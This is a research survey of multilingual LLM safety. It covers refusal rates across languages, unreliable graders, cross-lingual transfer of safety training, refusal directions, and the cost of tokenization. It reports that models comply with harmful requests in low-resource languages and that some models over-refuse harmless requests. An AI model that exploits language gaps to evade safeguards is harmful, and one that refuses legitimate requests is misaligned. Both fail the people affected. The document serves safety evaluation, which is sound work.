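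LinguaSafe, a test set in 12 languages, found that Claude gave fewer unsafe answers in Arabic and Thai than in English but was more likely to treat harmless requests as dangerous. Testing only harmful requests would have missed this overcaution. LinguaSafe dates from 2025, though, and Fable 5.1 did not refuse any harmless Arabic requests in Anthropic's API tests. Those tests cover seven languages, but not Thai.

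Safety filters can also flag harmless text. When researchers used Google's small Gemma 2B model as a filter on RTP-LX, a test set in 28 languages, it labelled up to 40% of harmless texts as toxic. Meta's Llama Guard made almost no such errors.

Attacks often look unusual, so some filters block requests that a language model rates as improbable, measured by average surprisal per token. In one study, such filters blocked 87.1% of harmless Bengali requests and 97.9% of harmless requests that mixed languages. A model trained on little Bengali gives ordinary Bengali sentences low probabilities, so the filter can't distinguish them from attacks.

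### Translation errors

Refusal rates are comparable across languages only if the model receives the same request in each, and translation can change the request. LinguaSafe found errors in 71% of its machine-translated Bengali requests and 36% of the Malay ones. Revision by language models and people reduced these shares to 12% and 3%. A test that used the unrevised translations could show a difference between Bengali and English even if the model treated both languages the same.

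Harmful text can be especially hard to machine-translate. SafetyBench, a test in Chinese and English, switched from ChatGPT to Baidu Translate because ChatGPT refused to translate some unsafe content and sometimes changed unsafe answers. It also dropped a whole category of political questions because the Chinese and English answers differed systematically.

In the institutes' exercise, Microsoft's Bing Translator often confused Cantonese with Mandarin, and a native speaker had to make extensive corrections. Names also caused trouble, because an English name left in a translated request mixes two languages and makes the test less effective.

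Even a correctly translated request can be harmful in one country and harmless in another. Canada's institute judged the Cantonese answers by the situation of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One request was meant to test whether the models would help violate the copyright of T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. That copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so helping with the request would not have violated it there.

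The choice of requests can affect safety test results more than the language does. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers 53% of the time on FLAMES, a Chinese test set that draws on Chinese philosophical values, but 1.6% and 3.1% of the time on two other Chinese test sets with simpler requests. Refusal rates from different test sets therefore don't show in which language a model is safer.

### Graders who don't know the language well

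Developers often use a language model to grade answers because human graders for many languages are expensive and hard to find. Vij and colleagues found that disagreement between their grading model and the human annotators was below about 5% in four of the ten languages, including English, and higher in the other six.

| Language | Answers on which the model and the humans disagreed |
|---|---|
| Korean | 6.7% |
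| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

For Japanese and Telugu, these disagreements are as large as the 10-to-15-point gap that the exercise found between English and other languages. A test graded only by the model could therefore miss such a gap or show one that isn't there.

Missing harmful content is the greater danger, because the grading model and human annotators disagreed most often over answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful information anyway, which the model often accepted. In one example, a user asked about a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The answer explained what the test would need and recommended getting legal advice. The grading model accepted it because it was factual and included a warning, while the human annotator rejected it because the level of detail encouraged the test.

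Suppose humans would accept 85% of a model's English answers and 72% of its Japanese ones. If the grading model is accurate in English but wrongly accepts another 13% of the Japanese answers, both languages score 85% on the test.

Human graders make mistakes too. Most languages had only a few graders, who sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same request again. But when an English answer and its counterpart in another language got different grades, over 80% of the time it was because their content actually differed.

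Refusals are also harder to recognise in some languages. Vij and colleagues report that answers in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tend to avoid a direct "no", which would be impolite. In Cantonese, the models sometimes just offered a legal alternative or advised the user against the plan. A program that searches for set phrases would miss such refusals even if the phrases were in the right language.

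Consistent labeling can matter more than the amount of text available. In a comparison of hate speech detection in four languages, the best system scored higher in Bodo, a language of northeastern India, than in English (F1 of 0.85 versus 0.81). Bodo had the least text of the four, but its annotators agreed with each other much more often than the English annotators did.

### Incoherent answers

Models produce more nonsense in languages they know poorly, and safety tests differ in how they count it. In a Telugu example from Vij and colleagues, a model was asked whether a named man in Yokohama was someone's biological parent. It described him as a film star, then switched to English and discussed where the actress Reese Witherspoon was born. The model did not refuse, but its answer would not help anyone trying to invade the man's privacy.

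An answer that doesn't help with the request would count as harmless under Anthropic's definition. The program that grades LSR would count the same answer as compliance if it is long and contains no refusal phrase. The institutes require answers to be relevant as well as safe, and during the exercise they added a "not applicable" label for cases that fit neither grade.

A model might refuse 60% of harmful requests in one language, help with 20% and answer the other 20% with nonsense. The same answers then give a refusal rate of 60%, or 75% if the nonsense is left out, and a harmless response rate of 80%, which counts the nonsense as harmless. If a better model turned half of the nonsense into clear, harmful answers, the harmless response rate would fall to 70% while the refusal rate across all requests stayed at 60%, even though only the model's ability in the language had improved.

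### Token counts or scarce data

None of these tests can show whether high token counts weaken a model's safety behaviour. Languages with high token premiums often also have little pretraining text and even less safety training data, and any of the three could cause a low refusal rate. Lemofouet and colleagues name both fragmented tokens and scarce data as causes of poor transfer to low-resource languages. Faruna also blames tokenization, along with the dominance of English in safety training, but didn't count tokens or compare models with different tokenizers.

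Some results suggest that token counts aren't the main cause. Mandarin did worse than English in the institutes' exercise, although Chinese has a low token premium. In LSR, Yoruba had the highest refusal rate of the four African languages, although it takes more than twice as many tokens as English with GPT-4o's tokenizer. This is weak evidence, because the tests covered few languages and didn't use the tokenizers behind these token counts.

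The difference of up to 31 points between two models in Kiswahili doesn't show whether token counts affect safety results either, because the models differ in both tokenizer and training. To isolate the effect of token counts, researchers would have to train models on the same text with different tokenizers, give them the same safety training, and test them with the same requests.

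## Experiments on whether safety training carries over between languages

Developers seldom publish which languages their safety training covers. So when a model refuses a harmful request in Swahili, outsiders usually cannot tell whether it learned to do so from Swahili examples or from examples in other languages (cross-lingual transfer). Several research groups have therefore done the safety training themselves, in languages they recorded, and measured its effect in each language.

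### Training in English only

Li, Yong and Bach (2024) reported an early success in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*. They trained six open-weight models on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation, using direct preference optimization (DPO) to raise the probability of the non-toxic continuation relative to the toxic one. They then gave the models prompts in 17 languages, chosen because they tend to provoke toxic text, and generated 25 continuations of each.

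For mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. For Llama 3 8B, it fell from 64.2% to 20.1%. Li and colleagues think the drop was smaller in the larger models because they trained less than 2% of those models' parameters.

The training probably carried over because mGPT uses the same components for toxic text in many languages. The researchers found 36 neurons, out of 196,608, that contributed to toxic text. One of them raises the probability of the English word "propaganda" and of the first letters of its Russian equivalent. After the English training, the 36 neurons were less active in all 17 languages.

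Toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, the four languages with the least text in mGPT's pretraining. Li and colleagues measured how closely the model linked each language to English by testing how well its internal states matched 200 prompts to their translations. Toxicity fell more in languages with better matches (correlation 0.73).

All 17 languages have at least a moderate amount of text online, because the program that scored toxicity doesn't support languages with less. Avoiding toxic language is also different from refusing harmful requests, since a model can help with a crime in polite words.

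### Smaller gains in low-resource languages

Results for harmful requests were much less even. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, compared Llama 2 7B before and after safety training in ten languages. Five were high-resource languages, including English, and five were low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian and Urdu). They measured

harmful rate = harmful answers / (harmful answers + refusals),

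which leaves out irrelevant answers. The table gives average rates, with the reduction from the untrained model in percentage points.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | High-resource | Reduction | Low-resource | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 77.4% | | 80.4% | |
| Fine-tuned on safe answers in all ten languages | 57.4% | 20.0 | 70.6% | 9.8 |
| The same, followed by reinforcement learning | 66.0% | 11.4 | 78.0% | 2.4 |
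| Meta's official chat version | 35.6% | 41.8 | 57.0% | 23.4 |

In their text, Shen and colleagues give the reductions for Meta's version as 45 points for high-resource languages and around 20 for low-resource ones, which overstates the difference. All three reductions they print for high-resource languages are exactly 3 points too high, apparently because they subtracted from the low-resource starting point of 80.4% instead of the high-resource one of 77.4%.

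Leaving out irrelevant answers also hides how much more common they were in low-resource languages. Meta's version gave relevant answers to 90.8% of requests in high-resource languages but only 36.8% in low-resource ones, where most answers were neither harmful nor refusals. As a share of all requests, it therefore refused about 58% in high-resource languages and 16% in low-resource ones, and gave harmful answers to about 32% and 21%.

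Meta didn't publish the languages of its safety training, so we can't tell how much of the last row's result comes from transfer. In the two rows above it, every language had the same training examples in translation, but the low-resource languages still gained less. Shen and colleagues conclude that the problem probably starts in pretraining, where these languages have little text.

Translation quality could also explain their results, because a small translation model produced the examples and probably did worse in Kamba than in French. In a study of Hindi that Lemofouet and colleagues describe, 40,000 translated examples filtered for quality worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. The reinforcement learning also depended on a reward model, which scores answers during training. In the low-resource languages, the reward model picked the better of two answers only 49.4% of the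 time, no better than chance.

Shen and colleagues tested their explanation that scarce pretraining text causes the gap in harmful rate between high- and low-resource languages. They used ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with additional pretraining on multilingual text. After the same fine-tuning, ALMA's harmful rate was 2.4 points lower than Llama 2's in both groups of languages, so the gap stayed at 13.2 points. This gives little support to their explanation, but the test was weak, since the paper names only FLORES-200 as the source of ALMA's low-resource text, which has about 2,000 sentences per language.

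### Global and local harms

Safety training can also carry over from one kind of harm to another. Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, paid native speakers of eight languages to write roughly 900 harmful prompts in each language and label them as global or local. A global harm is recognisable anywhere, while recognising a local one requires knowledge of a culture or its history. One local prompt, in Filipino, asks why the Badjao, an indigenous group with little access to schools, shouldn't be educated.

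The researchers trained Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model from Cohere, in six of the languages. About 15% of the training examples were about safety. The table shows how much the share of harmful answers fell compared with the original model.

| Safety examples in training | Global harms | Local harms |
|---|---|---|
| Global only | 66.2% | 59.3% |
| Local only | 77.8% | 71.1% |
| Both | 64.3% | 59.7% |

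Training on examples of local harm reduced both local and global harm more than training on examples of global harm or a mixture of the two. Aakanksha and colleagues don't establish why. The result suggests that developers lose little by collecting examples from each culture instead of translating a standard English list.

Harmful answers fell by 79.0% in Arabic and 72.4% in Hindi, but only 32.1% in French. This shows that safety training can work in languages with non-Latin scripts when the training data includes examples in those languages. The experiment doesn't test transfer to new languages, because all six languages were in the training data.

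GPT-4 graded the answers and missed many harmful ones. On a sample, human graders judged 56.7% of the original model's answers and 30.5% of the trained model's answers harmful, compared with 30.8% and 14.4% for GPT-4. Training reduced the share of harmful answers by 46% according to the human grades and by 53% according to GPT-4's.

### Newer methods and shared safety pathways

Developers have long since replaced the models in these 2024 experiments, and training methods have improved. Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, compared a dozen methods on newer models and propose one of their own, which trains only what they call safety pathways. It has four steps:

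1. For each language, find the neurons that contribute strongly to refusing harmful requests but not to answering ordinary ones.
2. Link neurons in neighbouring layers if they tend to be active together on harmful requests, or if changing one changes the other. These links form the language's safety pathways.
3. Compare each language with English. Languages that shared more pathways with English were safer to begin with.
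4. Train only the parameters on the English pathways, using harmful requests with safe answers in English and in translation.

This changes 0.46% to 0.71% of a model's parameters. The table shows the share of unsafe answers from Llama 3.1 8B on MultiJail, the set of 315 harmful requests. MPO is a 2025 method that trains a model to prefer safe answers in other languages about as strongly as it does in a language where it is already safe.

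| Language | Before | Fine-tuning | DPO | MPO | Safety pathways |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.6% | 12.7% | 6.4% | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| Korean | 52.4% | 31.4% | 15.9% | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| Bengali | 49.5% | 31.8% | 22.9% | 12.4% | 10.8% |
| Swahili | 37.8% | 39.4% | 37.1% | 10.8% | 5.7% |

Ordinary fine-tuning and DPO did not improve safety in Swahili, much like the 2024 results for low-resource languages. The two methods designed for several languages brought safety in Swahili close to the level in English.

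These languages were in the training data, so to test transfer, Miao and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B five more times, each time leaving out one language and testing the model in it. On average, the share of unsafe answers in the omitted language fell from 10.1% to 3.9% on MultiJail and from 3.7% to 0.7% on a second test set. The largest drop on MultiJail was in Nepali, from 13.7% to 2.9%.

Some of the other gains are within the range of error. In Afrikaans, the drop in unsafe answers from 4.4% to 2.9% amounts to five requests out of 315. In Bengali, the rate fell from 13.0% to 7.3%, but the untrained model scored 20.3% on the same test set in another comparison in the same paper. If test settings alone can shift the result by 7 points, a gain of 6 points is weak evidence that the training worked.

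The choice of pathways matters more for some models than for others. On Qwen3-8B, training the chosen pathways reduced unsafe answers to 8.3%, compared with 24.9% for LoRA, a standard technique that trains a small number of added parameters. On Gemma 2 9B, both methods reduced them to 2.5%.

Other methods need few or no safe answers in the new language. Lemofouet and colleagues describe one that trains a model to represent the same request alike in every language and another that copies the layers most important for safety from one model into another. They also report that fine-tuning a safety-trained model on a new language can weaken its refusals, even if all of the new text is harmless.

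The newest model in these experiments is Qwen3-8B, from 2025, and all the models tested are much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Transfer may work better in larger models, which usually perform well in more languages, but these experiments can't show whether it does.

### A direction for refusal

Some researchers look for transfer inside the model instead of in its answers. At each layer, a model represents every token it reads as a list of several thousand numbers, its internal state. If we average the states for many harmful requests and for many harmless ones, the difference between the two averages is

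refusal direction = average state on harmful requests − average state on harmless requests.

Suppose a state had only two numbers, and the averages in English were (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The refusal direction would be the difference between them, (4, 0), so only the first number would distinguish the two kinds of request. If the difference in another language were (3, 0), it would be smaller but point the same way. Researchers compare directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

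In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated refusal directions for 14 languages using 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. In all three models they examined this way, the directions were approximately parallel across languages.

They also added the English direction to a model's internal states while it read harmful requests in other languages. Gemma 2 9B then complied with 0% of the requests in most languages, though in Yoruba compliance fell only from 58% to 28%. This shows that the direction has much the same effect in many languages, but the method isn't a finished safeguard, because a model that refused everything would also score 0%.

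Models can still fail to refuse a harmful request if their internal states don't clearly distinguish it from harmless ones. Wang and colleagues measured this separation with the silhouette score, which is close to 1 if the two groups of states are far apart and close to 0 if they overlap. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.50 for English but only 0.22 to 0.32 for German, Thai, Yoruba and Chinese. The states for harmful requests that the model answered lay between the two groups.

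The silhouette score doesn't reliably predict refusals. Yoruba scored higher than German in this model, but the model complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German.

The way Wang and colleagues selected requests may also make languages look more alike than they are. Before calculating a direction, they dropped the harmful requests that the model was unlikely to refuse. In Yoruba, this would remove most of the harmful requests and leave the few that the model handles as it does in English.

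### Languages in which models rarely refuse

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language among the 14. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and Tajik.

| Language | Complied with harmful requests | After adding the English direction | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
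| English | 4.9% | | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 0.169 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 0.065 |

Belarusian behaved much like the languages in the earlier study, and its refusal direction was close to the English one. In Bashkir and Tajik, adding the English direction only halved compliance, as it had in Yoruba. In layer 30, which Ivanova used for the comparison, Bashkir's own direction was at right angles to the English one. It matched better around layers 35 to 40, and Tajik's did around layers 20 to 25. The model may therefore form a similar signal in these languages, but at different layers.

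Whether a direction carries over depends on how well safety training has worked in the language it comes from. Directions from English and Belarusian affected refusals in the other languages too, while those from Bashkir and Tajik had no reliable effect in any language, including their own. This is to be expected, because a direction is defined as the difference between the averages for harmful and harmless requests, and that difference is mostly noise if a model treats the two nearly alike.

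Ivanova tested only one model and used machine translations. She checked them using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian, and was least confident about Bashkir. If some translations lost the harmful meaning, the model may have been right to answer them.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, asked whether the obstacle is the language itself or the cultural setting of a request. Native speakers of Twi (a language of Ghana), Hausa, Amharic and Swahili corrected machine translations of harmful English requests. They then wrote a second version of each, adapted to local life and ways of speaking. For both versions, the researchers calculated how much of the English refusal direction remained:

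share retained = (English direction · other direction) / (English direction · English direction).

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. If the English direction is (4, 0) and the other direction is (1, 3), the share is (4 × 1 + 0 × 3) / (4 × 4 + 0 × 0) = 4/16, or 25%. A negative share means that the other direction points partly opposite to the English one. The table gives the shares at layer 16, first for the literal requests and then for the adapted ones.

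| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 3.7% / 2.4% | 5.8% / 4.9% | 8.6% / 6.6% |
| Hausa | −0.6% / −2.9% | −1.6% / −3.7% | 1.0% / −2.2% |
| Amharic | 2.1% / 1.9% | −7.4% / −7.6% | −1.2% / 0.5% |
| Swahili | −7.4% / −7.7% | 27.3% / 27.7% | −1.1% / −2.3% |

Adapting a request to the local culture lowered the share in 10 of the 12 cases, by at most about 3 points. The literal translations had already lost nearly all of the English signal, so by this measure the language matters far more than the cultural setting. Swahili in Llama is the exception, and native speakers who read the models' answers also found that Llama refused somewhat better in Swahili.

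The shares may understate how much carries over, because they come from a single layer. Bashkir seemed unrelated to English at layer 30 but matched it better a few layers later. The two studies' results may also differ partly because Wang and colleagues kept only the harmful requests that a model tended to refuse, while Oppong and colleagues measured how closely requests in general resemble the English pattern.

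### Fragmented words or too little text

Tokenization may weaken refusals in languages that have few entries in a model's vocabulary, because their words are broken into small pieces. The model then has to work out the meaning of a word like "poison" from pieces that also occur in many unrelated words, which may leave it with a weaker representation of the word. If safety training has tied refusals mainly to the English representation, a request that uses the weakly represented word may not trigger them. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) suggests that this happens when safety concepts are "loosely bound across fragmented tokens", but says that the effect of tokenization on such behaviour has not been mapped.

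Scarce text could instead cause both the high token counts and the missed refusals, so the two would occur together even if neither caused the other.

The two explanations also overlap, because under a fixed token budget a high premium itself reduces how much content the model learns from.

Miao and colleagues reduced unsafe answers in Bengali from 49.5% to 10.8% without changing the tokenizer, so fragmented words don't prevent a model from learning to refuse. The fragmentation could still have contributed to the original gap.

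Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik are all written in Cyrillic, where most letters take two bytes, so bytes per letter can't explain why Belarusian did so much better. Belarusian shares many words with Russian, which probably gives it longer tokens and also lets the model use what it learned from Russian text, and either effect could explain the difference.

Oppong and colleagues name fragmented tokens as a possible source of error in their measurements and consider the problem worst in Amharic. If fragmentation were the main cause, Amharic should retain the least of the English direction. It did in Llama, but in Mistral both Hausa and Swahili retained less than Amharic, although they use the Latin alphabet. Mistral also answered one harmful Swahili request in coherent Swahili. It had evidently understood the request, so failing to piece together the words can't be why it didn't refuse.

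*IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for 12 South Asian languages, concludes that poor coverage of scripts doesn't cause the differences in safety between the languages. It bases this on two multilingual tokenizers, which processed 5,000 of its requests without a single "unknown" token. This is a poor test because the tokenizers come from models other than the benchmark's chat models, and a tokenizer that falls back to bytes never needs an unknown token, however many pieces it splits a word into.

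The benchmark's refusal rates are more informative. Models often refused requests in low-resource languages such as Odia, Punjabi and Telugu, and one Mistral model refused 61.6% of the Punjabi requests. If fragmented requests bypassed safety training, we would expect few refusals in these languages. But a high refusal rate doesn't necessarily show that a model is safe, because it may also refuse requests it doesn't understand.

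### When tokenization distorts the measurement

Token counts can also affect how researchers measure refusals. Oppong and colleagues estimated how likely a model was to begin its answer with a standard refusal such as "I'm sorry", in English or the other language. They averaged the log probability over the refusal's tokens to correct for Amharic refusals having more tokens.

| Language | Average log-probability per token | Probability of any standard refusal |
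|---|---|---|
| Amharic | −1.28 | 0.18% |
| Hausa | −1.56 | 3.57% |
| Swahili | −1.74 | 0.22% |
| Twi | −2.51 | 0.23% |

Models seem most likely to refuse in Amharic when refusals are compared by average log-probability per token, but least likely when they are compared by total log-probability. The average probably creates a bias instead of removing one, because if two refusals are equally probable as a whole, the one with more tokens has an average closer to zero and so looks more likely. The total is the fairer comparison between languages, as it is for a model's loss.

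Wang and colleagues' method has a similar weakness. They used the first token of a model's answer to judge whether it would refuse. If a tokenizer splits a script into single bytes, refusals and ordinary answers often begin with the same byte, so the first token can't be used to distinguish them.

### Tests that could separate the causes

Experiments that vary the token count while keeping the amount of training text the same could show whether tokenization affects how well safety training carries over between languages. The table lists four possible designs.

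| Design | What stays the same | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The same requests in two scripts | Language, content and model | The model may have read far more text in one of the scripts |
| Two tokenizers, same training text | Pretraining text, safety training and requests | Someone has to pretrain at least two models |
| The same text in smaller pieces | Language, script and model | The model has rarely seen words split that way |
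| Regression across many languages | Model | Developers rarely publish how much text they used per language |

None of the studies discussed here applies any of these designs to refusals, so none tests whether tokenization causes weaker safety. Researchers have used some of the designs to study abilities, though.

*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) uses the third design with school science questions. Splitting the same text into more pieces than usual generally lowered accuracy. Accuracy stayed fairly stable in English, and also in Spanish, German, French and Russian when the splitting was moderate. It fell much more in Dutch, Swedish, Croatian and Basque when the pieces became very small. Because the model and the text stay the same, scarce training data can't explain why accuracy falls as the pieces get smaller, though it may explain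 why the drop is larger in some languages.

The harm could come from the pieces being unfamiliar rather than from there being more of them. *TokSuite* (2025) attributes to unfamiliar pieces part of the harm from typing errors, which lowered scores by 0.21 on average in languages other than English and by 0.15 in English. In Turkish, a missing or misplaced space can turn two ordinary words into several meaningless pieces. ByT5 was less affected because it reads single bytes, and an error changes only a few of them. In normal use, a model has at least been trained on a language's usual pieces, so these tests probably overstate the effect of a high tokenization premium.

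Comparing texts within one language also keeps the amount of pretraining text the same. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on questions about dates and times. When converting times between zones, models made more errors on more fragmented dates in Hausa (correlation of −0.74 between fragmentation and accuracy) and Arabic (−0.54), but fragmentation and accuracy were hardly correlated in English, German or Chinese. Fragmentation may therefore do the most harm in languages a model knows poorly, in which case both explanations would be partly right. But the more fragmented dates may also be written in rarer or more difficult ways, which could account for some of the errors.

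A regression would need languages in which token counts and the amount of text don't go together, and there are enough of them. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) counted tokens in 111 languages with the tokenizer of Qwen3-30B and found that a language's script predicts its token count better than its resources do. Hindi has plenty of text but needs more than four times as many tokens as English, far more than many Latin-script languages with less text. Odia needs about ten times as many. Researchers could then estimate

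refusal rate = a + b × log(token premium) + c × log(amount of text),

where b shows whether the premium still matters among languages with the same amount of text. Public web collections could stand in for the unpublished training data. But if that stand-in is inaccurate, the premium may pick up part of the effect of scarce text, and b would look larger than it is.

Testing the same requests in two scripts would be the easiest option, and suitable requests already exist. The annotators for *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* wrote roughly 900 harmful Hindi prompts in Latin letters, and the researchers converted them to Devanagari for their experiments. GPT-4's tokenizer needs far fewer tokens for Hindi in Latin letters than in Devanagari, while GPT-4o's needs about the same number for both. If token counts matter, refusal rates for the two versions should differ more in a model with a tokenizer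 like GPT-4's than in one with a tokenizer like GPT-4o's. The main difficulty is that refusal rates could also differ because of a general lack of Hindi text in one script. Testing both kinds of model would help, because that lack would affect both.

The strongest test would start from two models that differ only in their tokenizers. Foroutan and colleagues trained such models with 3 billion parameters, and Lee and colleagues trained some with 1.5 billion, but both groups tested only the models' abilities. The test would then give each model the same safety training and the same harmful requests, which would take little compute compared with pretraining. If the model with more even token counts across languages also refused more evenly, that would be direct evidence that tokenization contributes to the gap in refusals between languages.

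## Price, speed and energy of using models in different languages

Providers usually charge developers by the token, so languages with a higher token premium cost more to use. In *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (2023), Ahia, Kumar and colleagues compared the cost and usefulness of OpenAI's API (its paid interface for developers) on benchmarks in 22 languages. Speakers of many of these languages paid more and got worse results. They also tended to live in regions where the service was less affordable.

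High prices and poor results can have different causes. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026) attributes poor results to the small amount of online text in the languages of low- and middle-income countries. *The African Language Tax* found almost no correlation (0.04) between GPT-4o's accuracy and the premium across 15 African languages. Wolof had a premium of 1.52 and an average score of 37%, while Amharic had a premium of 7.36 and a score of 59%. However, Amharic was the only one of the 15 with a premium above 2.3, so the result is weak evidence about very high premiums.

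When a language needs more tokens than English and the model is also less accurate in it, the two effects on cost multiply. If a language needs 3 times as many tokens and the model answers 60% of questions correctly in it, compared with 90% in English, each correct answer costs 3 × 90/60 = 4.5 times as much as in English.

### Bills for African and Nordic languages

*The African Language Tax* calculates a year's charges for a chat service with a million requests a month, each with 1,000 words of input and 1,000 words of output. It uses GPT-5's tokenizer and June 2026 prices of $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The last column shows how many words fit in a 128,000-token context window (the most text a model can take in at once). N'Ko is a West African script for languages such as Bambara.

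| Language | Yearly bill | Relative to English | Words in the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | $183,000 | 1.00 | 105,000 |
| Hausa | $247,000 | 1.35 | 78,000 |
| Swahili | $281,000 | 1.54 | 68,000 |
| Yoruba | $339,000 | 1.85 | 57,000 |
| Zulu | $412,000 | 2.26 | 47,000 |
| Amharic | $1,345,000 | 7.36 | 14,000 |
| N'Ko | $1,630,000 | 8.92 | 12,000 |

The calculation multiplies 1,000 by each language's own tokens per word, so these bills are for 1,000 words of each language, not for a translation of 1,000 English words. As estimates for translated text, they can be too high or too low. Câmara's premium of 6.76 for the whole Universal Declaration of Human Rights would lower the Amharic bill to about $1.23 million. The premium of 2.37 for Yoruba programming lessons in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* would raise the Yoruba bill to about $433,000.

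The paper's estimate of a 12.5-fold cost for Amharic includes a multiplier of 1.7 for the fall of the Ethiopian birr against the dollar. The exchange rate makes AI more expensive in Ethiopia, but it doesn't widen the gap between Amharic and English, because a company in Addis Ababa pays for English tokens in dollars too.

The extra cost is tiny for someone who asks a few short questions. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* estimates that a thousand programming questions and explanations of about 50 tokens each cost 18 cents more in Yoruba than in English, counting only the input. The loss of context is more noticeable, since a 128,000-token window holds only as much Yoruba text as would fit in 54,000 tokens in English. The Yoruba figures are tentative because speakers validated only the Bengali and Hindi translations. Mixing languages saves tokens. The longer Bengali lessons had an average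 premium of 1.50, but 1.79 when written mostly in Bengali script, with few English programming terms.

Speakers of languages from rich countries pay a premium too. For *The Nordic token tax*, Silfverström (2026) sent about 3,000 sentences to twelve recent models from nine developers. Silfverström co-founded Klang, the AI company that published the study, but anyone can repeat the counts. The table shows some of the premiums on FLORES-200.

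| Model | Swedish | Norwegian | Danish | Finnish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.32 | 1.37 | 1.38 | 1.75 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1.34 | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.61 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.39 | 1.56 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.41 | 1.40 | 1.45 | 1.69 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.55 | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.87 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1.68 | 1.66 | 1.73 | 2.00 |

The Swedish and Norwegian translations are within 0.2% of the English text's length in characters, so longer text can't explain their premiums.

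Claude has the lowest Swedish premium, using 1.32 times as many tokens for Swedish as for the same text in English, but it may not use the fewest tokens for Swedish. Anthropic's 2026 tokenizer needs nearly 60% more tokens for English than its competitors' tokenizers do. If Opus 5.5 uses that tokenizer, it needs about 1.32 × 1.58 = 2.1 times as many tokens for a Swedish text as competitors need for the English version. That would be more than Kimi needs for the same Swedish text, if Kimi's English count is typical.

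With OpenAI's tokenizers, Swedish and Hausa both have a premium of about 1.35. That premium is much harder to afford in northern Nigeria than in Sweden. Ahia and colleagues found this link with income.

### One month's bill in two languages

Suppose a company's assistant handles 100,000 exchanges a month. In English, each exchange has 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens. The company pays $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The model has a context window of 128,000 tokens and generates 100 tokens per second.

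| | English | Language with a premium of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens per month | 200 million | 600 million |
| Input cost | $500 | $1,500 |
| Output tokens per month | 50 million | 150 million |
| Output cost | $500 | $1,500 |
| Total cost | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Share of the window per exchange | 2.0% | 5.9% |
| Time to write an answer | 5 seconds | 15 seconds |

A conversation that has to fit entirely in the context window can last 51 exchanges in English but only 17 in the other language.

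The bill triples only if all the text is in the other language. Developers often give a model standing instructions, which users never see and which can stay in English. If these make up 1,500 of the 2,000 input tokens, the second bill falls from $3,000 to $2,250.

The next table shows the example with other parts changed. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and providers usually charge for these tokens as output even if they hide them from the user. In the example, the reasoning takes 1,500 tokens in English.

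| Case | English bill | Other bill | Ratio | Wait, English | Wait, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | $1,000 | $3,000 | 3.0 | 5 s | 15 s |
| Reasoning in English | $2,500 | $4,500 | 1.8 | 20 s | 30 s |
| Reasoning in the user's language | $2,500 | $7,500 | 3.0 | 20 s | 60 s |
| Model at half the price, with a premium of 5 | $500 | $2,500 | 5.0 | 5 s | 25 s |

Hidden reasoning in English makes a response more expensive, but it also reduces the ratio between the price in another language and the price in English. The ratio falls further as English reasoning makes up more of the output.

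The half-price model saves the company $500 a month compared with the original, even though its tokenizer is worse. But its answers take 25 seconds instead of 15, and only ten exchanges fit in its context window.

Price differences between models can far outweigh tokenizer differences. In the yearly bills from *The African Language Tax*, GPT-3.5 needs a third more tokens for Amharic than GPT-5 but costs $286,000 instead of $1.35 million. Llama 4 costs $20,000 and Gemma 4 about $50,000, although Gemma 4 has the lower Amharic premium. The paper attributes Gemma 4's advantage over GPT-5 to a factor of 3 from the tokenizer and 6.4 from the price, but the 6.4 covers only input prices. With output included, Gemma 4's tokens are about 9 times cheaper, which together with the tokenizer's factor of 3 accounts for the full 27-fold difference.

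The paper also concludes that developers can switch to a more efficient tokenizer without giving up quality, because premium and accuracy were uncorrelated across languages in GPT-4o. A comparison within one model doesn't support this conclusion, since a developer who switches tokenizers also switches models, and the new model may be worse at Amharic.

With a flat subscription, both users pay the same price. If the provider limits the number of messages, it bears the cost of the extra tokens. If it limits tokens, a user whose language needs three times as many tokens gets a third as many exchanges. Under either limit, that user waits longer for answers and fills the context window sooner.

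### Which language to reason in

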